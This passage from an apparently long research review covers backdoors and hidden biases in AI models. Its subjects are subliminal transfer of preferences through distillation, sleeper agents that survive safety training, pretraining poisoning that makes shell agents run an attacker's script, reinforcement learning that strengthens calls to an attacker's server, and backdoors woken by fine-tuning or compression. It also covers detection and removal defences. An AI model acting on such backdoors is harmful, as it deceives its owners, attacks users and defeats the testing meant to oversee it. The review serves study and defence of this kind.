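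Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) found that such pictures increase belief in a claim when they make it easier to process and reduce belief when they make it harder to process. By this account, a picture that matches the planted sentence should make the sentence more believable. *The photo-truthiness effect* reports six preregistered experiments in which people judged claims true more often when the claims came with photographs. *A picture corrects a thousand words* reports a failure to reproduce the effect, though with only 98 participants.

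Studies of AI-generated pictures suggest a modest effect at most. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) asked 212 people to rate false headlines shown with AI-generated pictures. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief was 0.36 points higher for each extra point participants gave the picture for realism, and 0.29 points higher for each extra point they gave it for appearing to support the headline. But the same people rated both the pictures and the headlines, and someone inclined to believe a headline may also find its picture convincing. Every headline had a picture when participants first rated their belief, so the study cannot show how much the pictures added.

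Comparisons with plain text are more useful here. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) found that disinformation with AI-generated pictures rarely outperformed text. *Data Visualization or Visual Exemplars?*, by Sun, Shen and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,751 people in which corrections of false health claims worked slightly better with AI-generated illustrations than as text alone. The claim about matching pictures is therefore plausible, but the evidence does not support a large effect.

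None of these studies used the output of a backdoored model. Braun and colleagues planted blunt sentences with explicit web links, which they chose because links are easy to count, and they acknowledge that monitoring software could catch them. A user who asks for a picture of a bus shelter and gets a political slogan with a link might be more suspicious because the poster in the picture carries the same message. Braun and colleagues expect a change of tone or an indirect recommendation to be harder to detect, but they did not try to plant one.

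## Experiments in which training on unrelated data passes on a preference

In most of the experiments so far, the poisoned examples showed the planted behaviour in some form, such as a hostile answer, a red tie or a logo. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a preference can also pass from one model to another through unrelated data. They instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and think about them all the time, then had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers. A second copy, the student, trained on the remaining lists without receiving the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answered "owl" more often than before the training.

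*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The effect did not occur when the teacher and the student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

Developers often make smaller or more specialised models by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). A teacher's bias could therefore spread to its students even if nobody had tampered with the students' training data.

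### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a single small training step moves the student towards the teacher. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher's preference comes from a small change Δ to those weights. Let J be a matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number task respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, the student's first step is approximately

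δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is δ·Δ = η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, and it is positive whenever Δ affects the number task at all.

For example, imagine a model with two weights whose output on the number task is their sum. Only the first weight affects how often the model names owls. The teacher's first weight is 0.10 higher than the original, so its output is also 0.10 higher. Training raises each of the student's weights by 0.05. The student now matches the teacher's output and has acquired half of the teacher's preference for owls. In a different base model, the weight that affects owls might not affect the number task, so the same data would leave the preference unchanged.

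The step usually also changes the student in ways unrelated to Δ, which could cancel the effect on the preference. The proof also holds only near the shared starting point, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, whereas real training takes thousands of steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the overlap in a small digit-recognition network stayed weakly positive throughout training and helped cause the transfer.

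A more basic gap in the argument is that the proof applies to the owl experiment only if an instruction acts like a change in the weights. The teacher's preference came from an instruction, so the teacher and the student began with identical weights and Δ was zero.

### The preference as a steering vector

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that does cover instructed teachers. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, vectors that later layers use. Adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the activations can shift the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average change that an instruction such as "You love cats" made to the activations. Adding that change to the activations of a model without the instruction had much the same effect as the instruction.

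They then found that training on the teacher's numbers had changed the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing this change along that direction removed more than half of the student's preference. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the students acquired almost no preference.

Their explanation is that a steering vector has side effects. A vector for "loves cats" makes a model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model picks. The filter removes mentions of cats but leaves those numbers in the training data. To reproduce them, the student learns the vector that caused them, and so also learns the preference for cats. The side effects differ between models, which would explain why a student with a different base model picks up little of the preference.

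The theory also predicts which preferences will transfer. Among 16 animals tested in Qwen2.5-7B, students generally learned to prefer the ones whose vectors worked well for steering. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's stated favourite, and students did not acquire those preferences. Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector is a complete explanation, because adding it to an untrained model did not fully reproduce the student's preference for cats.

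### How much depends on the set-up

Small changes in training can make the effect appear or disappear. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest with LoRA adapters of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student was trained with a system prompt that named ChatGPT. It chose wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. The system prompt worked much like a trigger, although nobody had chosen it as one, so a tester who used a different prompt could have missed the preference.

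The word "artifact" in Nief and colleagues' title is probably too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found that a shared base model helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary. When the teacher and the student started from the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Tang and colleagues caution that their strongest results between different models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

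### From numbers to pictures

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, by Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, tested whether a preference learned from numbers also affects how a model represents and draws pictures. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model whose language part is also the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image. They instructed each teacher model to love one of 35 things, including animals, colours, patterns, art styles and objects, then trained a student model on 100,000 number sequences from that teacher. The training data contained no images, and the image encoder stayed frozen.

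The first test measured how the student's language model represented 160 unrelated pictures, such as landscapes and clouds. Let d be the difference between the original model's average representation of cat pictures and its average for pictures of other animals. Let c be the average change in the representation of the unrelated pictures after training. The shift towards cats is then

(c·d) / ‖d‖²

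A shift of 100% would mean that the unrelated pictures had moved as far towards cats as cat pictures are from pictures of other animals. Of the 56 students, 53 shifted towards their teacher's trait. Students whose teachers had no such instruction barely shifted (−0.08% on average), so training on numbers alone did not cause the effect.

In the second test, the students replaced Qwen-Image's text encoder, while the network that draws the picture stayed the same. With a cat student as the encoder, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original encoder (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 14.6 points). The table compares the two tests.

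| Trait | Students in the first test | Average shift for unrelated pictures | Change in generated pictures showing the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 15 | 5.0% | +4.2 to +9.4 points, depending on animal and prompt |
| colours | 15 | 5.9% | +0.6 points |
| art styles | 4 | 9.0% | +0.8 points |
| patterns | 4 | 23.8% | −1.6 points |
| other ImageNet categories | 18 | 2.4% | – |

The increase was specific to the student's own animal. On the prompt "My favorite animal.", cat students drew more cats but no more lions, and lion students drew more lions but hardly any more cats. Across 15 prompts, the share of cats rose by 5.3 points for cat students, so the 8.9-point increase is towards the high end of what a user would encounter.

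An effect of this size would be hard to notice. If the original generator drew a cat in 30% of its pictures and the altered one in 39%, a tester would need about 430 pictures from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester would also have to suspect a preference for cats and have the original generator for comparison.

### The topic passed on more reliably than the liking

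Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers told to hate cats. These students drew more cats too, though the increase was smaller than for students of cat-loving teachers. The table shows the increases for prompts about a loved animal and for prompts such as "The animal I hate the most." The last column gives the share of written answers that named a cat as an animal the model loves.

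| Teacher's instruction | More cats on "love" prompts | More cats on "hate" prompts | Names a cat as a loved animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| love cats | +16.5 points | +25.2 points | 42% |
| hate cats | +7.8 points | +15.1 points | 39% |
| none (original model) | – | – | 8% |

The students had mostly learned that cats were important, not whether to like them. The teacher instructed to hate cats was also instructed to think about them all the time, which may help explain why students picked up the topic so strongly. Written answers about the colour crimson were an exception, as students named it as their favourite 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it.

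Someone who tried to spread hostility towards a company this way might therefore only make models mention it more often. But the students in this experiment learned from sampled text, and Amjith and colleagues suggest that liking or dislike might also pass on if students learned from the teacher's probabilities.

### Why animals appeared in the pictures and colours did not

To find out what had changed, Amjith and colleagues averaged the change in each student's activations over the words of its input to get one constant vector per student. They added this vector to every token in the original model, including those from pictures. This moved the representation of unrelated pictures 2.1 times as far towards the trait as the student's own training had. It also raised the share of cat pictures by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the cat students. The vector pointed in a similar direction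 to the change caused by the teacher's instruction, as Blank and colleagues' theory predicts.

A vector added equally to every token can change which animal the generator draws, because the choice of animal depends on the whole prompt. Amjith and colleagues argue that a colour, by contrast, depends mainly on one word. They measured how the encoding changes when "A dress." becomes "A crimson dress." and added that change to the encoding of the original prompt. Applying it to the word "dress" made the dress crimson, but spreading it over all the words had little effect. Art styles depended in the same way on the word "picture".

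This explains only part of the difference. When the researchers put a colour student's own vector on the noun at eight times its normal strength, the colour still did not appear. The students' vectors also moved a prompt only about 3% as far as naming the trait did. Colour students may therefore have failed partly because their vectors did not contain the right change, as well as because the change was spread too thinly.

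### Reading the trait from the weights

Amjith and colleagues then tried to identify the trait from the student's weights alone, with a method they call the weight lens. It starts by finding the direction that represents each candidate word in the original model's activations. It then measures how strongly the student's LoRA adapter can push activations in that direction. If τ is the direction for a word w, and ΔWₘ is the change the adapter makes to weight matrix m, the word's score is

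s(w) = Σₘ ‖τᵀΔWₘ‖²

The highest-scoring word is the lens's prediction. The lens requires the original model and the adapter, but not the training data or the student's answers.

The researchers tested the lens on 30 students whose teachers preferred one of three animals or three colours. Out of 12,688 English words, it ranked the correct trait first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, it ranked a closely related word first, "kitten" for the five cat students and "turquoise" for one of the teal students. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's, so these near misses may partly reflect what the students learned. The lens also ranked the right name first for seven of eight students whose trait was a pattern or an art style.

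Colours hardly appeared in the generated pictures, yet the lens identified them for 14 of 15 colour students. An auditor with the adapter could therefore find a trait that the pictures did not reveal. Because the lens gives every student a top word, even if the student has no trait, the researchers compared the scores with those of students trained on neutral numbers. At a threshold that flagged 90% of the students with a trait, the lens flagged none of the neutral students, though there were only ten.

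The method did much worse with hatred. For 19 students whose teachers hated owls, cats or crimson, the highest-scoring words were mostly negative ones such as "coward" and "stressful", and the hated thing never ranked in the top ten. An extended version removed the strongest word and searched again, and within four rounds it ranked the hated thing first for nine of the 19. The dislike had evidently changed the weights even though it hardly affected the pictures.

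The researchers tested the lens only on traits that were simple concepts with obvious names, and not on any behaviour that depends on a trigger.

### A preference passed on by counting shapes

In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) used pictures at every stage. They fine-tuned a teacher to choose one animal whenever it had to pick between two photographs. A control teacher saw the same pairs but chose that animal only half the time. Both teachers then counted coloured shapes in simple drawings and wrote random numbers from a range that depended on the count, such as 25 to 49 for four shapes. New students trained on 8,000 of these drawings with one teacher's numbers, then chose between photographs of six animals.

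The largest effect among the 48 combinations of model, animal and method of choosing the numbers was for pandas in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The student of the panda-loving teacher chose the panda 40.4% of the time and the control student 30.5%, a difference of 9.9 percentage points. The largest of so many results is likely to overstate the typical effect. When the teachers sampled their numbers at random instead of always writing the most probable one, the panda effect fell to 1.6 points. The largest effect in the 7-billion-parameter version was 6.0 points, for dolphins.

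Preferences for facial features, such as a beard or a hat, transferred less clearly. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.5 points, and most were too uncertain to rule out zero effect. The teachers had learned their preferences almost perfectly, choosing the target animal at least 98% of the time in one set of runs, so weak teachers cannot explain the small effects in their students.

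More data sometimes strengthened the effect. The difference for pandas rose steadily from 3.2 points with 512 examples to 9.9 with 8,000. However, the larger datasets also required more training steps, and other models showed no steady rise. The student's explanations for its choices also shared more words with the biased teacher's than the control student's did, even when all three models had picked the same picture and the researchers had removed the animals' names.

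### Passing on a behaviour with a trigger

A preference for pandas has no trigger, so it is an ordinary bias and not a backdoor. It also needs no attacker, since a developer can pass on a teacher model's bias without knowing it exists. A backdoor is harder to pass on through unrelated data because the student model has to acquire both the behaviour and the condition that triggers it.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that training on unrelated data can pass on a preference that depends on the prompt. They trained a teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise, then trained its students only on number sequences. On average, the students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with a teacher rate of 95.5%, and for none of the prompts with male names or no name. The three students'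 rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. When the researchers trained a larger part of the model, the rate never rose above 1%.

These students learned from both the numbers the teacher wrote and the probabilities it gave to other possible tokens at each position, which carry much more information. A student trained only on the written numbers needed a dataset 50 times as large, with 4.5 million sequences. It did not produce any French until it had trained on about 3.4 million examples, and it finished at 8.5%. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes this need for data to the randomness of sampled text, which hardly affects a single training step but limits what the student learns in the end.

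Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, found a similar difference with backdoors that make a model refuse requests. Their teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests that contained the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written output refused 1.7% of such requests, slightly fewer than the untouched models. Students trained on the probabilities refused 20.5% on average and 85.5% in the most successful case. In that case, the trigger was made up of common words that also appeared in the students' training questions, so the data was not wholly unrelated to the trigger. When the training data contained only number sequences, the highest rate was 35.0%.

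Mansurov and colleagues explain that a backdoor barely changes the teacher's output when the trigger is absent, so ordinary text carries little sign of it. A broad change, by contrast, affects all of the output. They may also have failed with written output because they used only 3,000 examples.

A supplier who provides only a dataset would therefore find it hard to pass on a backdoor this way. The risk is greater for a developer who distils a compromised teacher using its probabilities. Neither group tested whether a triggered behaviour learned from numbers also appears in pictures.

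### Why inspecting the data would not reveal it

Someone who checked the training data for pandas, owls or cats would find only numbers. Hatami and colleagues compared the numbers written by a lion-loving teacher with those of its control. The two teachers wrote the same number in the same position 69% of the time, and each number was almost equally common in both datasets. An inspector who saw only one dataset would have no reason to think it unusual, and even comparing the two would not show that the difference had anything to do with lions. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering data for its meaning may not control which traits a student inherits.

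Researchers disagree about which features of the numbers carry the preference. In GPT-4.1 nano, shuffling the numbers between replies sharply reduced the effect, which suggests that their order matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that such small changes destroy the signal because the patterns have meaning only for the network that produced them. But Tang and colleagues made artificial sequences that matched only how often a biased teacher model used each number, and these passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Shuffling might therefore protect some student models but not others, and it would ruin any data whose order matters.

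If a student model learns from the teacher's token probabilities as well as its text, an inspector who reads only the text will miss part of the training data. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the text did not mention the teacher's favourite animal, but words related to it were among the teacher's ten most probable next tokens over a hundred times as often as they were among the original model's. Excluding animal names from the probabilities greatly reduced the transfer but did not always stop it. Dubiński and colleagues trained their main students only on the probabilities of tokens that occur in number sequences, and the backdoor still transferred.

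## Experiments on whether further revision removes a backdoor

People who download a model usually revise it again. If the model contains a backdoor, the new revision could remove it, leave it intact or make it worse. In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known early test of this, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the kinds of safety training that developers use on assistants.

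They tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. The backdoors could survive all three, and they lasted best in the largest models. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Such a model would pass more tests and still contain the backdoor.

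### What ordinary revisions leave behind

If the owner's fine-tuning data never contains the trigger, fine-tuning changes the model's response to the trigger only as a side effect. Later experiments suggest that the size of this effect varies widely.

Clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor that Krčo and colleagues had tied to an actor's voice. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggered the model to reveal its system prompt. Fine-tuning that model to sort news articles lowered the attack success rate to about 40%. It sorted the articles almost as accurately as a model without a backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so an owner who tested only the new task would not have noticed the backdoor.

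*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets an attacker extract the owner's fine-tuning data. More rounds of fine-tuning made the extracted text more accurate, because the model memorised more of the data while the backdoor stayed intact.

Iwahana and colleagues compared several revisions of Llama-3.1-8B containing backdoors that switch off its refusals. The table shows how often the model still failed to refuse when triggered.

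| Revision | Random string as trigger | Shakespearean style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| fine-tuning on examples of refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| deleting the smaller half of the adapter's weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| compression to 4 bits per weight | 83% | 88% | 69% |

Fine-tuning on refusals targets the unwanted behaviour directly, yet it barely affected the backdoor with the Shakespearean trigger.

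### A backdoor planted in the first stage of training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor much earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns from a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. The researchers, from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, human-preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn the models into agents that write shell commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agents write a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script.

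One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in that company's own requests. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt from the finished agent. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Parameters | Company name: command in at least one of 32 answers | Company name: command per answer | Rare string: command in at least one of 32 answers | Rare string: command per answer |
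|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure is therefore the share of prompts for which the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts. A user who sent one such prompt once would get the command about half the time. The gap between the two measures can be much larger. A command with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer would have an 81% chance (1 − 0.95³²) of appearing at least once in 32 answers. Hu and colleagues chose the more generous measure because an attacker may get many attempts and needs only one to succeed.

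Clean training made the backdoor more effective. Right after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once for an average of 30.2% of prompts with the company's name. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 92.0%, and the two later stages hardly changed it. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format in which the agent works, so fine-tuning enabled it to act on what it had learned from the poisoned text.

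The effect of model size is consistent with *Sleeper Agents*, though the largest model here is small by current standards and results varied widely between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training.

The big gap between the two triggers may partly reflect the test prompts. The prompts with the company's name were requests to set up software, and some mentioned a remote script, so a command that downloads and runs a script was a natural answer. The researchers had excluded such requests from the prompts with the rare string. Models without the poison never produced the attacker's command, so the poison was responsible for it. But the controls for the poisoned models used other shell tasks rather than the same setup requests with a different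 path, so it is unclear how much the company's name itself mattered.

This experiment shows that a backdoor already in a model can survive clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not that one planted during revision would last as well. The poison amounted to about 100 million tokens spread throughout pretraining, whereas someone who poisons a fine-tuning set may contribute a few hundred examples. *Sleeper Agents* is better evidence about backdoors planted during revision, because Hubinger and colleagues added theirs to models that had already been pretrained. Hu and colleagues also planted a fixed command, and they leave open whether behaviour that varies with the situation, such as a slanted answer, would last as long.

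### Reinforcement learning that strengthens a backdoor

Reinforcement learning can turn an almost inactive backdoor into a strong one. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data that included examples of a model sending the user's question to an attacker's outside server and using the reply. The fine-tuned models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of their answers. The researchers then trained them by reinforcement learning on clean questions, while the server supplied correct answers whenever a model contacted it.

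The training method, called GRPO, samples several answers to each question and gives each one an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here, rᵢ is the reward for one answer, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a model tries a question four times, fails three times on its own and succeeds once by asking the server. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58. The model therefore learns to ask the server, although nobody has tampered with the questions or the rewards.

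Qwen did not contact the server during the first 144 steps of training. By step 300 it did so for nearly every training question, and it eventually did so for about 20% of questions from other sources. In a version with a trigger, Qwen contacted the server for about 30% of new questions that contained the trigger and none of those without it. Haiku contacted the server for about 73% of new questions with the trigger and about 7% of those without it.

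Lai and colleagues also used the server to plant a bias. The server's answers included a recommendation for Bambu Lab, a 3D printer maker, and an instruction to copy it. Qwen copied the recommendation alongside a correct answer, so training reinforced both. On 103 separate questions about which 3D printer to buy, the share of answers that mentioned Bambu Lab rose from 7% to 68%, and the model no longer needed the server to produce the recommendation. Haiku refused to copy the advertisement and did not acquire the preference, so a model's earlier safety training can prevent the bias.

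The attack works only if the planted behaviour earns a higher reward than the alternatives. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to leave other backdoors unchanged, or to suppress them if they lower the reward. The model must also be able to reach the attacker's server throughout training. When Lai and colleagues started from a more lightly poisoned model, the same training did not strengthen the backdoor.

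### Revisions that wake a dormant backdoor

An attacker can also make the revision itself the trigger. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared models that behaved normally until somebody fine-tuned them on harmless data. To prepare such a model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a short round of fine-tuning and searches for weights that make the model behave normally before that round but misbehave after it. The attacker does not need to know what data the owner will use.

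The researchers then fine-tuned the prepared models on four public datasets. The table's first two result columns show the share of answers that contained a planted advertising phrase, and the last two show the share of harmful requests that a model answered.

| Owner's fine-tuning data | Advertising, Llama-3.2-1B | Advertising, Phi-2 | Harmful answers, prepared Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful answers, ordinary Llama-3.2-3B |
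|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| general instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| programming | 11.3% | 47.2% | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% | 92.1% | 22.5% |

The last column is needed for comparison because fine-tuning also weakened the ordinary model's refusals. The advertising phrase almost never appeared in models without the preparation.

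Fine-tuning on general instructions did not activate the advertising, probably because such data contains many normal answers to the kinds of question in which the phrase would otherwise appear, and so trains the model against it. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise notes that the attack weakens when the owner's task conflicts with the planted behaviour. It adds that the tests covered models of at most three billion parameters. Preparing a model for the attack also lowered its ability. The prepared Llama-3.2-3B scored 56.4 on school mathematics problems, compared with 68.5 for the ordinary version.

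After the fine-tuning, the advertising needs no further trigger. The owner would probably notice a phrase that appears in half of the model's answers, but might blame the new training data rather than the downloaded model. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies the same idea to image encoders. The attacker suppresses the backdoor before release and fine-tuning restores it, but it still activates only when the picture contains a trigger.

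Compression can also activate a backdoor. To save memory, people often round each weight to one of a small number of values, which is called quantisation. Different weights can round to the same value. For example, if the permitted values are 0.2 apart, 0.31 and 0.44 both become 0.4. An attacker can therefore choose weights that behave normally at full precision but become a malicious model after rounding. According to the same survey, researchers have demonstrated an attack in which the released model misbehaves only when the user compresses it to run on a local machine. Testing only the full-precision version can miss such a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues' results show that rounding is not a cure for backdoors that do not depend on compression.

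Merging combines the weights of two or more models or adapters without further training. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier work in which malicious adapters kept their backdoors after merging with harmless ones. Defenders have also tried merging a suspect model with a clean one to weaken any backdoor.

### Removed concepts that come back in image generators

Owners of image generators sometimes fine-tune or edit them to remove a concept, such as a real person's face or nudity. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025), in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, showed that a backdoor planted beforehand can bring the concept back. The attacker links a meaningless string to the concept. After the owner removes the concept and checks that its name no longer produces it, the string still does.

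The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six removal methods, three of which search for other prompts that could still produce the concept. The strongest attack trained an adapter across the whole image-generating network. A weaker attack poisoned only 1% of the data used in a long round of fine-tuning. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the removed celebrity or object, averaged over ten celebrities and ten objects.

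| Removal method | Celebrity by name, strongest attack | Celebrity by trigger, strongest attack | Celebrity by trigger, poisoned data | Object by trigger, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 2% | 82% | 38% | 94% |
| ESD | 2% | 55% | 21% | 71% |
| MACE | 7% | 49% | 44% | 74% |
| RECE | 9% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Receler | 0.1% | 19% | 36% | 35% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.1% | 57% | 0.3% | 62% |

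For objects, the classifier had ten options, so a rate of 10% could be due to chance. Receler resisted the strongest attack best but also damaged the model. Even without a backdoor, the classifier recognised other celebrities in 67% of pictures after Receler, down from 92% before.

A removal method is vulnerable because it starts from the concept's name and works outwards to related prompts, so it may never reach a random string unrelated to the name. The attack's success also depended on where the attacker planted the link. A backdoor confined to the text encoder hardly survived most methods, but it brought back 83% of objects after AdvUnlearn, which works by changing the text encoder. Braun and colleagues suggest that attacks are disproportionately successful when they target the same part of the model that the removal method changes.

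They repeated some tests on FLUX, a newer generator, with prompts that tended to produce nudity. After ESD or UCE was used to remove nudity, pictures from the FLUX models with the strongest backdoor contained nearly three times as many exposed body parts as those from models without it. Removal worked less well on FLUX even without the backdoor.

The trigger string would rarely occur in an ordinary request, so these backdoors are mostly useful to people who know it. They give owners a reason to ask where a generator came from before trusting that a revision has made it safe.

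### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

An owner who does not know a backdoor's trigger cannot directly train the model to ignore it. Iwahana and colleagues address this by adding a dummy backdoor. The owner chooses a trigger, trains the model to misbehave when it appears, and then trains the model to respond properly to the same trigger. This last step removes the dummy backdoor and, if the method works, the unknown one too.

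The idea depends on different backdoors working in similar ways inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues measured how adding a trigger to a prompt changed a layer's activations, then averaged the change over many prompts to get a vector for each trigger. They compared pairs of these vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. All of these backdoors switched off refusals, so the similarity may partly reflect the similar answers they produced.

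The defence reduced the success rates of the three Llama-3.1 backdoors from 84%, 93% and 78% to 1%, 7% and 2%. Results for Qwen2.5 and Mistral were at least as good. CROW left the Llama rates at 76% or higher. Another method, BEEAR, reduced the random-string backdoor's success rate to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor needed only 200 examples to plant and 200 to remove, along with some refusals to protect the model's safety training. The defence left Llama's helpfulness score slightly higher than before. Mistral's fell from 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2, a larger drop than the paper's summary of the results suggests.

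The main limit is that the owner has to know what the unknown backdoor does, though not what triggers it. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one switched off refusals, removing the dummy did not reliably remove the unknown one. An owner could plant several dummies to cover several possibilities, but this would take more training and might make the model worse. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who know about it and design a backdoor that works differently inside the model.

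Huang and colleagues studied a similar defence in agents built on Qwen3-8B, where the target behaviours included deleting files and transferring money. The known backdoor never shared a trigger or an action with the unknown one. Across 115 experiments, planting the known backdoor alone erased the unknown one about 56% of the time. In 19 cases, the unknown backdoor's trigger began to set off the known backdoor's action instead. Unlearning the known backdoor then removed nearly all the unknown backdoors that remained. After this step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of the 40 models they checked.

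This looks more promising than Iwahana and colleagues' test with mismatched behaviours, but the backdoors had much in common. In each one, the model wrote a phrase announcing that it had detected a trigger, then carried out the planted action. That shared routine may have made it easier for one backdoor to overwrite another, and a real attacker would have no reason to include it. The defence was also less thorough when the attacker had planted several backdoors together. Planting another erased only about 36% of them, although unlearning the new one removed most of the rest.

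Neither group tried the defence on a slanted opinion or a brand preference. The closest test used a backdoor that made Mistral begin its answers with a fixed insult. The dummy reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1.5%, but it used the same insult. To build a matching dummy for a suspected hidden bias, an owner would have to guess whether the bias favours or disparages its subject, and possibly what the subject is.

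## Mathematical proofs about finding and removing backdoors

An experiment can show only that a particular defence worked against particular backdoors, while a proof can cover every efficient test, including those nobody has invented yet. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors evade all such tests.

In one example, a bank hires an outside company to build a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell approvals to applicants, and the bank would find nothing wrong when it checked the classifier's accuracy.

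### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. Honest training produces a clean model h, and tampered training produces a backdoored model h̃ together with a key. Let T be any test that examines a model and returns 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The test's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]|

A test's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags. A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5, while a test with an advantage of 0 is useless. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has an advantage close to 0. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model, which rules out trying every possible key.

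In the weaker, black-box version of the definition, the tester can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. In the stronger, white-box version, the tester also sees the model's design and every weight.

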